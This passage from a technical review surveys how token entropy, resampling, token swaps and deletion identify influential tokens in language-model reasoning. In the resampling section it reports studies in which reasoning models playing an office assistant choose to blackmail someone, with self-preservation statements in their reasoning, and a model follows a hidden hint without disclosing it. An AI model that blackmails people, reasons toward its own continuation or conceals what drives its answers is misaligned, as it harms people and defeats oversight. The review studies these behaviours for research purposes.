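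Ranking positions by content entropy instead of total entropy changes which ones come out on top. In the distilled model's own solutions, only 57% of the positions in the top 20% by total entropy are also in the top 20% by content entropy. The figure is 16% for the base Qwen2.5-1.5B's own solutions.

All of these numbers depend on the word list. The main list leaves out mathematical operators, because they are part of the calculation, but includes "check", "verify" and "let", which others might count as content. When Papamichalis and Ruane added 81 function words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, the scaffold-driven share for Pythia-410M rose from 0.4% to 28.9%. In the distilled model's own solutions, the share of high-entropy tokens that counted as scaffold rose from 32% to 64%. The contrast between old and new models therefore holds for one fixed list and may look quite different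 with another. The models also have at most 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the shares apply to the much larger models now in use.

### Averaging over several tokens

High entropy at a single token can reflect either a momentary choice of wording or a passage in which the model is unsure how to proceed. Chen and colleagues try to distinguish the two by averaging entropy over a window of consecutive tokens, starting with the current one. For example, if a connective has an entropy of 1.2 nats and the next three tokens have zero, the four-token average is 0.3 nats. Four consecutive tokens with entropies of 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 nats average 0.55. The window average therefore ranks the second passage higher, even though the connective has the highest single-token entropy.

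Chen and colleagues compared how well windows of different sizes identified tokens critical to the reasoning. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the critical tokens and raises few false alarms. Windows consistently beat single tokens, and windows of four to eight tokens did best. Windows of 16 to 32 tokens did worse because they include too much routine text.

This gain makes sense if single-token entropy often picks up punctuation and interchangeable words, as Chen and colleagues report. It still depends on which tokens count as critical, and a high F1 score doesn't show that changing those tokens would change the answer. A window also includes later tokens, so its value can't be computed until the model has already chosen the first token and written the next few.

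### Uncertainty about the next token and use of the context

Next-token entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are, but not how much of the earlier text the model is drawing on. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with attention entropy. A language model uses attention to weigh earlier positions when it computes the next token, and these weights sum to 1, so they have an entropy too. Li and colleagues divide it by the logarithm of the number of visible positions to scale it from 0 to 1. Attention spread evenly over 10 positions out of 1,000 gives 0.33, and attention spread evenly over all 1,000 gives 1.

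Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between attention entropy and next-token entropy was −0.19. Each measure therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the other, at least in a linear fit. Crossing them gives four groups of tokens:

| | Attention on few positions | Attention on many positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Next token uncertain** | An undecided step that rests on a few premises | An undecided step that draws on much of the text |
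| **Next token predictable** | A routine step with a few clear sources | A predictable transition that gathers evidence from many places |

Low-entropy tokens may still matter to the reasoning, as with the predictable transition in the last cell. If a model sums up five earlier results in a highly predictable sentence, next-token entropy is low throughout, even though the sentence may combine much of the argument.

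Attention entropy doesn't measure importance either, and Li and colleagues warn against using it that way. Their main analysis averages over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism, in a single middle layer of the model. If ten heads each focus on a different position, the average looks diffuse even though every head is selective. Other layers may also sort the tokens differently.

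### Successful and failed attempts

Average token entropy over a whole attempt tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with each of six RLVR methods and sampled answers to a fixed set of 200 questions. In all 12 trained models, failed attempts had a higher average token entropy than successful ones.

Failed attempts might have higher entropy only because they come mostly from hard questions. To test this, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison within questions for which a model had produced at least eight successes and eight failures, which left 40 to 57 questions per model. Failed attempts still had higher entropy in all 12 cases, and the 95% interval excluded equality in 10. The other two cases were the models trained with GTPO, which had driven their entropy close to zero.

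This is good evidence that uncertainty and errors are associated, though it comes from one model family and one training run per setting. It doesn't establish that uncertainty causes the errors. A mistake may instead make the model less certain, because its later steps no longer fit together.

Chen and colleagues report that correct answers to hard problems contained more high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones, while correct answers to easy problems contained fewer. The result for hard problems can hold even if high-entropy tokens make up a smaller share of correct answers, because the study counted tokens and correct answers to hard problems were also longer. For example, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens with 15% high-entropy tokens has 450, while a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens with 20% has 400. A claim that good reasoning has "more entropy" therefore means little unless it is clear whether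 "more" refers to a total or an average.

Low uncertainty doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked attempts by the average probability of their least likely tokens, a measure closer to surprisal than to entropy. They had GPT-4o-mini grade the reasoning out of 100. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the grade rose from 85.7 for the most confident half of attempts to 88.5 for the most confident tenth. For Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7, even though 79.3% of the answers in that tenth were correct.

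Some of the fall in entropy during training, known as entropy collapse, may come from a drop in the number of failed attempts, which have higher average entropy than successful ones. For example, if failures average 0.5 nats per token and successes 0.3, raising the success rate on a question from 40% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.42 to 0.34 nats, even though the model's predictions are no more certain in either kind of attempt.

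A model with very low average token entropy can still solve problems in different ways. The GTPO models had almost no token entropy but still got 61% and 71% on MATH-500. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by strategy and computed an effective number of strategies, which gives less weight to rare ones. The GTPO models kept 84% and 86% of the original number. This is possible because choosing evenly among three strategies adds only 1.1 nats of entropy to a whole solution, or about 0.001 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. However, the GTPO models kept fewer strategies than the other methods' models of the same size and were the least likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 tries, so the loss may matter.

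Yu and colleagues tested the covariance relation for changes in entropy, which had done badly in tests by Hao and colleagues. It predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints (95.5%), with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. The results probably differ because the formula was given different inputs. Yu and colleagues appear to have used the actual changes in the model's scores between checkpoints, which already include the effects of clipping, shared weights and the optimiser. Their result supports the relation as a description of how score changes alter entropy, but it doesn't show that those score changes can be predicted from the rewards.

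Positive covariance, the kind that lowers entropy, was also much more concentrated in failed attempts than in successful ones. About 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 93% of it in failed attempts, compared with 5% to 13% in successful ones. These ranges leave out GTPO, where tied values blur the 1% cutoff, and one run that broke down during training. This fits the four cases that Hao and colleagues distinguish, where entropy falls at the few unlikely tokens in failed attempts and at the likely tokens in successful ones, which make up most of the text.

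## Experiments that resample or swap tokens

Entropy shows where a model's next token is uncertain, but not whether the token picked there changes the final answer. To test this, researchers stop a model partway through a text, either let it continue many times or force a different next token, and compare the final answers.

### Forking Paths Analysis

The most detailed method is Forking Paths Analysis, which Bigelow and colleagues introduced in 2024. It examines one text at a time:

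1. The model answers a question by always writing the likeliest token. This answer is the base path.
2. At each position in the base path, the software lists up to ten tokens that have a probability of at least 5%.
3. The model continues the text 30 times from each of those tokens.
4. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
5. The software combines the answers at each position into a distribution, weighting them by the probabilities of the branching token and the continuation.

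If 60% of continuations sampled just before a token end in answer A, and 95% of those sampled just after it do, that token settled most of the remaining uncertainty about the answer. A statistical test checks for such abrupt changes along the base path, and a text counts as having a forking point only if the data clearly favour at least one change over none.

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on seven tasks with about 30 questions each. They found at least one abrupt change in 63% of texts for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% for a general knowledge exam, and around 30% for each of two sets of maths problems and a set of trivia questions. They found changes in only 7% of short stories and in none of the answers about coin flips.

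In one trivia question, the right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. There the model wrongly named Mia Sara as the actress born on a certain date, and nearly all continuations after that ended with Sara's name.

In a physics question, the fork came at the first digit of the result. The model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, and wrote 9.8 when the right answer was 8.9. These two probabilities imply an entropy of at least 0.99 nats, so the forking token also had high entropy.

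A third fork, in a grade-school maths problem, came at a punctuation mark. After "weekly consumption", the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket and $504 if it wrote "by". Both answers were wrong, but the case shows that a scaffold token can change the final answer even when a reader wouldn't see it as a decision.

The study also estimated the chance that a model finishes a text without drawing a token that would shift the answers sharply, by about 42 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. This chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. It can be low even when the risk at each position is small. For example, if ten positions each carry a 10% risk, the chance of avoiding such a token at all ten is only 35%.

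### Sampling noise and real forks

Thirty continuations per branch give a noisy estimate. If an answer's true share is 50% at two neighbouring positions, estimates from 30 continuations at each will differ by more than ten percentage points in over a third of cases. With 200 continuations this happens about 4% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never happens.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent sensitivity to single tokens is noise of this kind. They used two 8-billion-parameter models to generate 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations per branch. They branched at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only at every sentence for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, because its texts are much longer.

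The curves became smoother as the number of continuations grew. The share of each answer stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, and changed sharply only at a few forking points. The clearest curves, with 1,000 continuations per branch, come from only two questions, but the larger dataset supports the same account. If the jitter in the curves is purely sampling noise, it should be proportional to one over the square root of the number of continuations, which gives a slope of −0.5 on a logarithmic scale. The measured slopes were between −0.476 and −0.490.

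This regularity reduces the sampling that the analysis needs. *Forking Fast* first locates the forking points statistically, then pools the answers from neighbouring positions between them. When it branched at every fourth token, pooling was equivalent to having 3.3 times as many continuations if there were 30 per position, and 5.0 times as many if there were five. When it branched at every token, the gains rose to 7.3 and 22.1 times. The original method used about a million tokens per text. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues estimate that pooling cuts this by a factor of about 15 between forks, or 4 if the analysis must also find the forks as accurately as before.

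The savings are smallest near large jumps, where accuracy matters most. Pooling helped near jumps of 10 percentage points, made no difference near jumps of 15, and did slightly worse than the raw data near jumps of 20. With 30 continuations, skipping more positions also raised the error near forks, from 0.067 when branching at every fourth token to 0.159 at every sixteenth, where the analysis in effect missed the fork. The method's 90% intervals contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time, so the estimates are safer to use without them.

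The continuations were also short, at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model. It is unclear whether the smooth curves would also appear in large models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

### How much entropy a forking point must have

Neither paper on forking paths compares its forking points with token entropy. Some of the relationship follows from arithmetic, however. Before the model writes a token, the distribution of final answers is the average of the distributions that would follow each possible token, weighted by their probabilities. If the model then writes a token with probability p, the distribution changes by

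after − before = (1 − p) × (after − other)

where "other" is the average distribution that would have followed the remaining tokens. The share of any answer can therefore jump by at most 1 − p. A token with a probability of 97% can't move it by more than three percentage points.

On a base path the model always writes the likeliest token, so a large jump can happen only where no token was very likely. The entropy there therefore can't fall below a certain minimum.

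| Jump in an answer's share | Highest possible probability of the written token | Lowest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90% | 0.325 |
| 20 points | 80% | 0.500 |
| 40 points | 60% | 0.673 |

The last value is almost exactly the 0.672-nat cutoff that Wang and colleagues found for the top 20% of tokens in their sample. The largest forks on a base path are therefore high-entropy tokens by that standard, though smaller ones may not be.

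Under ordinary sampling, a large jump can occur at a low-entropy position when the model draws an unlikely token. If the position splits 95/5 and the model draws the rarer token, the jump can be at most 95 points. This limit depends on the surprisal of the drawn token, not on the entropy of the position.

A high-entropy token is very unlikely to be a large fork. Each new token moves the model's chance of getting a question right, given the text so far, up or down. These moves average out to zero, and the chance ends at either 0 or 1, so the squares of the moves add up on average to q(1 − q), where q is the chance at the start. That is at most 0.25. A text of any length can therefore contain, on average, no more than about six jumps of 20 points (0.25 / 0.2²) or 1.6 jumps of 40 points.

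In a 1,000-token solution, 200 tokens are in the top 20% by entropy. At most about 3% of those 200 can be jumps of 20 points, and under 1% can be jumps of 40. Selecting tokens by entropy can catch most of the large jumps, but almost none of the tokens it selects will be large jumps.

### Resampling whole sentences

Branching at every token takes too much compute for long chains of thought, so some researchers resample one sentence at a time. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues repeatedly have a model continue from the point just before a sentence. They keep the continuations in which the new sentence means something different, and compare their answers with those that follow the original sentence. In two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, sentences that organised the reasoning, such as plans, had more influence than calculation steps.

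This partly reflects what resampling can detect. If the plan already determines a calculation, the model will write the same numbers again, so resampling produces hardly any alternatives to compare. The later steps can still need those numbers.

Resampling also misses a sentence's influence when the model returns to the removed idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly until the idea no longer returns. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where a model acting as an office assistant can blackmail someone. For each model, they used 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

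With a single round of resampling, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When the researchers counted only the texts in which the idea never came back, sentences that formed a plan seemed more important than the rest. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. A one-off change to a token may also understate its influence, because the model can make the same choice again later in the text.

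A model's answer can shift gradually, without any forking point. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They picked 40 questions where the hint worked, and for each they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first part of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

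The hint seems to have influenced the model through many small choices. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint, which suggests that it reconsidered less. A search for single decisive tokens, by entropy or by resampling, would probably miss this kind of influence.

### Swapping tokens between a base model and its trained version

Reinforcement learning changes a model's choices at relatively few positions, and *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those positions account for the improvement. The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, one with a cautious recipe called SimpleRL and one with DAPO, which allows larger changes. At each position, it measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.693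 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

In the forward test, the base model writes the solution, but the trained model picks the token wherever the divergence exceeds a small threshold. The reverse test swaps the two models' roles. The table gives results on the 2024 AIME problems.

| Test | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
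|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL's choices in the base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| The base model's choices in SimpleRL's text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO's choices in the base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| The base model's choices in DAPO's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On the 2025 problems, changing just 13 tokens raised the base model's score from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%. Random swaps brought almost no improvement, so the gain doesn't come from merely disturbing the text.

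This is strong evidence that the trained model's advantage lies in a small share of its token choices and that the base model can produce the rest of the solution. But the trained model supplied both the places and the tokens, so the result doesn't show that the base model was 38 tokens away from solving the problems unaided. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, which means the improvement came from many choices in each solution rather than one or two decisive ones.

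Entropy only partly predicts where these choices are. Positions that training left unchanged mostly had low entropy. With SimpleRL, the positions that changed were concentrated where the base model's entropy was higher. With DAPO, they were spread over a wide range of entropies and included positions where the base model was confident.

The clipping limit in training seems to explain part of this difference. Meng and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model with DAPO twice, once with the usual limit of 28% and once with 20%. With the higher limit, a larger share of the changed positions were ones where the base model had low entropy, which makes sense because a strict limit mainly holds back rare tokens. How well entropy predicts where training will change a model therefore depends on the training recipe. The study shows this relationship in histograms and does not report a correlation.

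Even at confident positions, training rarely promoted a token that was very unlikely under the base model. Where the two models clearly differed, the DAPO model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time, and the base model gave it a probability below 1% in only about 5% of cases.

The sampling settings make some of the swaps more drastic than they seem. Both models used a common rule that keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 70%, so a token with a probability of 70% or more is always chosen. At such positions, the swap inserted a token the base model would never have written under these settings, even if it gave that token a probability of 20%.

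### Separate temperatures for high- and low-entropy tokens

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve AIME problems with one sampling temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another at the rest, varying one while keeping the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at low-entropy positions could make the text nonsensical and did much more harm than raising it at high-entropy positions, where a moderate increase improved accuracy. They conclude that high-entropy tokens act as forks and that keeping them uncertain helps.

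Much of this contrast would appear even if high-entropy tokens were not decision points, because raising the temperature affects low-entropy distributions more. Doubling the temperature only changes a 60/40 split to 55/45, but it changes a 99/1 split to 91/9, so a token that the model should almost never write now appears at one such position in eleven. There are also four times as many low-entropy positions as high-entropy ones. Raising the temperature at low-entropy positions fills the text with broken words and wrong digits, which shows that these tokens matter too, because they have to be right.

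Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. Halving it turns a 60/40 split into 69/31, but turns a 99/1 split into 99.99/0.01, which can hardly affect the text, so it is unsurprising that only the high-entropy positions respond. The drop in accuracy when the temperature was lowered at those positions is more informative. It suggests that variety there helps with hard problems, although the experiment can't separate the few positions that matter from the many where the likely tokens are synonyms.

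### Direct comparisons of entropy with influence

No published study appears to measure the overlap between the highest-entropy tokens and the forking points found by full resampling. Several smaller comparisons each measure something slightly different.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, looked at jumps in entropy from one token to the next rather than its level, because entropy often stays high for a while after a decision. For each problem in MATH-500, they took five positions from the top tenth of jumps and five from the bottom tenth, and had the model rewrite the rest of the solution 16 times from each. The 16 rewrites gave an average of about 10 different final answers after large jumps and 7.5 after small ones (0.63 and 0.47 per rewrite).

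The difference is in the expected direction but modest, and part of it may be due to how early each position comes in the text. Rewriting everything after a position also redoes all the later choices, so an early position will usually lead to more varied answers than a late one. Zhou and colleagues don't describe matching the two groups on this. If answer distributions hardly change between most neighbouring tokens, as *Forking Fast* found, position could matter a good deal.

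Zhou and colleagues also tested a method that repeatedly cuts a draft solution, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and keeps or rejects the result based on the probability the model assigns to the whole text. Cutting at entropy jumps instead of random positions raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.4% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.1% to 79.0% for its maths-trained version. Three other models gained between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

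*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) reports that entropy is high near both the start and the end of a solution. Replacing high-entropy tokens near the start changed accuracy markedly, while replacing those near the end had little effect. Tokens with similar entropy can therefore differ greatly in influence, depending on whether they come before or after the main steps.

In *R-Stitch*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved and a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong. They looked in the small model's text for the first token whose inclusion made the large model's answer wrong. Entropy just before these tokens was higher on average than in the text as a whole.

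Most of the small model's tokens had an entropy of zero, so almost any token where the model had a real choice would exceed the average. Each text also has only one answer-flipping token, so a detector based on high entropy would flag many other tokens for each one it caught. False positives are acceptable in *R-Stitch*, which lets the small model write and switches to the large one when entropy is high. This made generation up to 3 to 4.1 times as fast with similar accuracy.

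Discourse markers such as "Wait" often have high entropy. In *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate a larger one and identified the types of token that accounted for most of the disagreement left after training. These were mainly formatting, digits and discourse markers. Knocking them out hardly changed the small model's reasoning performance. However, the researchers chose the tokens by disagreement, not entropy, and a result for whole types of token can't show whether a particular "Wait" mattered.

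*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) takes high-entropy positions as candidates, then swaps in the alternative tokens and checks whether the continuations differ. The check removes positions that entropy wrongly flags because their likely tokens are near-synonyms. This method takes a fraction of the compute needed to branch at every position, but it misses any influential token that the entropy filter has already discarded.

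### What forced swaps show about ordinary generation

The least favourable result for entropy comes from swapping tokens. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, took 500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. At each position in a correct solution, they replaced the token with the model's second choice and let the model finish, always choosing the most likely token. If the final answer became wrong, they counted the original token as causal. They then ranked tokens by entropy and by two scores that estimate how much disturbing a token changes the model's final answer. At every cutoff, the top of the entropy ranking contained fewer causal tokens than the top of either other ranking.

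The test inserts the second choice however unlikely it is, which puts entropy at a disadvantage. Suppose a model has written "17 × 23 = 39" and gives the final digit, 1, a probability of 99.9%. The second choice is a wrong digit, and forcing the model to write it may well ruin the solution. This doesn't violate the mutual-information bound, which covers only tokens that the model samples itself.

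Estimating how much a choice matters in ordinary generation requires multiplying the effect of a swap by the probability of the swapped-in token. If a wrong digit has a probability of 0.1% and always leads to failure, it lowers the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the model chooses between two equally likely methods, and one succeeds 20 points more often, its accuracy is 10 points lower than if it always took the better one. A forced-swap test would rank the digit above the choice of method, while a test based on the model's own sampling would reverse that order.

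Using a single continuation per swap adds noise. If the model gets a question right only slightly more often than not, a harmless rewording could change its answer. Sampling many continuations after each token would separate these accidents from real effects, but would take about as much compute as Forking Paths Analysis.

Forced text can also make a sentence's influence look smaller than it is. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the chain of thought. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts had almost no effect on the final decision. When they instead resampled until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. Handwritten sentences had no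 visible effect on the next few lines in 24.5% of blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones, which suggests that models often ignore or override text that doesn't fit what they were writing.

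## Experiments that delete tokens from the reasoning

Deleting part of a finished chain of thought tests which parts contain information that the model can use. Researchers score every token or sentence, keep only the best-scoring share in its original order, and have the model answer immediately from the shortened text. If the answer is still right, the model didn't need the deleted part. Most of this work aims to reduce the compute that reasoning takes, and several methods use entropy as the score.

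### Two opposed claims

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, argue that low-entropy steps are redundant. They split the reasoning into steps at blank lines and replaced the lowest-entropy steps with a marker for the missing text. On 50 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its full accuracy with 80% of the steps removed. Accuracy began to fall at 40% when they removed random steps, and immediately when they removed high-entropy ones. On MATH-500, the 80% cut left accuracy at 88.2% with 30% less reasoning text. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

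Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025) argue in *PEAR* that high-entropy tokens are mostly noise. They kept only the lowest-entropy tokens of Qwen3-4B's reasoning on four maths benchmarks. Accuracy was stable or slightly better when they kept 80% or 60% of the tokens, and fell sharply when they kept 40% or fewer. Keeping 80% removes the top 20% by entropy, the same share that Wang and colleagues call forking tokens.

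The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions, because both found that low-entropy tokens are worth keeping when tokens are deleted individually. Li and colleagues also tried this kind of deletion, and accuracy dropped significantly once 20% of the tokens were gone. They attribute the drop to syntax, since removing common words and operators can make an important step unreadable.

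Neither study shows that choosing steps by entropy made the deletion safe. Huang and colleagues had no random baseline. Li and colleagues had one, but they matched it on the number of steps rather than the amount of text. The 80% of steps with the lowest entropy were short and held only about 40% of the tokens, while deleting 80% of steps at random removes about 80% of the tokens. Random deletion was harmless up to about 40% of steps, which removes about as much text as the low-entropy method removed safely. The remaining 60% of the tokens were in the highest-entropy fifth of the steps, so deleting even a few of those steps removed a lot of text.

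Li and colleagues support their method by proving that a step's entropy, like a token's, limits how much information it can give about the answer. The proof doesn't guarantee that deleting steps is safe. A model that always writes the most likely token produces a chain of thought fully determined by the question, so the chain adds no information in this sense. The model may still need the chain because it can't do the whole calculation all at once. QwQ-32B scored 79.1% on the 2024 AIME with its full reasoning and 62.1% with none.

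On grade-school problems, the same model scored 94.1% with its full reasoning and 93.9% with none, so a deletion test there can't distinguish a good selection of tokens from a bad one.

### Random deletion at equal length

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio et al., 2026) compares entropy-based deletion with random deletion of the same number of tokens. The researchers tested two models each from OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, with up to 120 billion parameters. The tasks were three years of AIME problems, MATH-500, the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model wrote eight solutions per question, and the researchers kept between 1% and 90% of the reasoning.

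In the table, the random columns give the share of full-text accuracy that remained, averaged over all retention rates. The other columns give the difference from random when whole sentences with low or high average entropy were kept.

| Model | AIME 2025: random | Low entropy | High entropy | ZebraLogic: random | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.930 | −0.001 | −0.080 | 0.950 | −0.045 | −0.007 |
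| Qwen3-14B | 0.932 | +0.011 | −0.064 | 0.951 | −0.043 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.777 | −0.001 | −0.082 | 0.936 | −0.016 | −0.018 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.914 | −0.124 | −0.056 | 0.973 | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.872 | −0.129 | −0.060 | 0.876 | −0.026 | −0.052 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.832 | −0.023 | −0.082 | 0.888 | +0.016 | −0.027 |

Keeping high-entropy sentences was worse than keeping random ones in every row. Keeping low-entropy sentences was at best about as good as keeping random ones, and for two models it was much worse on the AIME problems. The random columns also show that these texts are repetitive enough for a model to lose a large random part of its reasoning and still answer correctly. Almost any method of choosing sentences will therefore seem to find redundant ones, which is why earlier results looked so impressive.

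With at most 30% of Qwen3-14B's reasoning left, keeping low-entropy sentences scored 0.07 higher than keeping random ones on both the 2024 AIME and GPQA-Diamond. The claim in the paper's abstract that entropy had no advantage in any setting is therefore slightly too strong. Such gains were small, though, and didn't carry over to the other model families.

### Why low-entropy tokens looked useful in mathematics

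Deleting individual tokens gave a different result. For Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME, deleting random tokens preserved 49% of full accuracy on average, while deleting low-entropy tokens preserved 82%. On ZebraLogic, deleting low-entropy tokens preserved no more of the model's accuracy than deleting random ones.

Candussio and colleagues attribute the gain to digits. When a number comes next, the model chooses among ten digits instead of its whole vocabulary, so the entropy is usually low. Digits also make up much of the content of a maths solution. A rule that keeps low-entropy tokens therefore keeps the numbers, which could help even if low entropy doesn't itself make a token useful.

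To test this, they added one rule that kept only tokens containing digits and another that kept low-entropy tokens without digits. Both did very poorly. Qwen3-4B kept 5% of its accuracy with the numbers alone and almost none with the other low-entropy tokens. This doesn't confirm the explanation, because neither rule leaves readable text. One problem asked for the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. Given the lowest-entropy tenth of the tokens, which formed a string of digits and operators, gpt-oss-20b correctly answered 27. With either of the other two selections it answered 729, even though "27" appeared several times in the digits-only selection.

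### Putting the original activations back

Candussio and colleagues then separated the effect of which tokens were kept from the effect of the damaged syntax. As a model reads, it computes internal values called activations for each token at every layer, and these can draw on all the text before that token. The researchers ran the model on the full reasoning, saved the activations, and put them back in at the retained tokens when the model read the shortened version. A retained "7" then carried some information from the deleted sentences that had led to it.

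The next table shows how much of the reasoning the six models needed, on average, to retain 90% of their full accuracy on the 2025 AIME.

| Tokens kept | Text alone | With original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | not reached | 9% |
| Low entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Low entropy, no numbers | not reached | 70% |
| High entropy | 93% | 78% |

With readability controlled for, keeping only numbers worked best, and low-entropy tokens without numbers did far worse than random ones. This is good evidence that digits explain the advantage in mathematics. On ZebraLogic, keeping only numbers was worse than keeping random tokens for all six models, even with the original activations. But digits don't explain the result for gpt-oss-20b on ZebraLogic, where low-entropy tokens beat random ones by 0.09 without any patching, and removing the numbers made no difference.

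Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a larger model's reasoning. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, they report that pruning tokens by entropy produced worse students than pruning with a scorer trained for the purpose. Most of the gap disappeared when they stopped the entropy method from deleting mathematical tokens.

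Each saved activation can summarise deleted text, so the 9% figure does not mean that 9% of the words hold the solution. Candussio and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the whole chain, and the random row supports this, because a randomly chosen third of the positions was nearly enough. The rule that keeps digits may also have had an unfair advantage, because AIME answers are whole numbers and the rule can keep the answer itself wherever the reasoning states it.

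### Restated answers

Papamichalis and Ruane measured how much such leaks matter. They had two 1.5-billion-parameter models solve maths problems, then removed the boxed final answer and deleted part of the remaining text. They based some scores on the full next-token distribution and others on content tokens only, leaving out connectives and formatting.

At first, content scores seemed a large improvement. The distilled model answered 19.9% of grade-school problems correctly when it kept the half of its reasoning tokens with the highest entropy, and 52.2% when it kept the half with the highest content entropy. Raw surprisal and content surprisal gave almost the same two accuracies. Content scores beat raw surprisal in all five combinations of model, task and length.

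But models often state the answer in prose before they box it. The last quarter of the reasoning still contained the correct answer in 79% of cases, compared with 37% for a random quarter of the tokens. So Papamichalis and Ruane deleted the final sentence and every restatement of the correct answer, then repeated the test. These are the distilled model's results with half the text kept.

| Text kept | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removing restated answers |
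|---|---|---|
| Highest raw surprisal | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Highest content surprisal | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Random scattered tokens | 38.7% | 12.4% |
| One random contiguous block | 61.6% | 40.5% |
| The last half | 75.1% | 39.1% |
| Everything | 75.5% | 41.2% |

With the answers removed, even the complete reasoning lost almost half of its value, so much of the original accuracy came from copying them. Tokens chosen by content score did about as well as random scattered tokens, while a random unbroken block did nearly as well as the whole text. No method of scoring tokens beat such a block in any of the five combinations. When more of the text was kept, content scores still beat raw surprisal, with 35.3% against 10.6% when three quarters remained, but the random block reached 42.2%.

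The correction is rough because it misses answers that the model paraphrases and removes some genuine reasoning from the final sentence. The models are also small. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a similar problem in tests that corrupt reasoning instead of deleting it. Errors in the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 76 percentage points when the solution ended with an answer line, and by 4 points when it didn't. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters mostly repeated the wrong answer, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1% of the time. Larger models may therefore be less likely to copy a wrong answer, though they could still take a correct one from the text.

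A deletion test can make a score seem to find important tokens when the gain has another cause. A random baseline has to keep the same number of tokens, and it should include unbroken passages, because scattered tokens lose their syntax whichever score is used to select them. The test also needs to remove restated answers and measure how well the model does with no reasoning.

### Scores that use the answer

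Tokens may still differ in usefulness, even though entropy failed to identify the useful ones. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) scored each token by how much erasing its activations lowered the probability of the correct answer. On 100 maths solutions, the tokens with the highest scores preserved more than random tokens or tokens chosen by position. However, computing the score requires knowing the correct answer in advance, and a token that restates the answer would probably score high.

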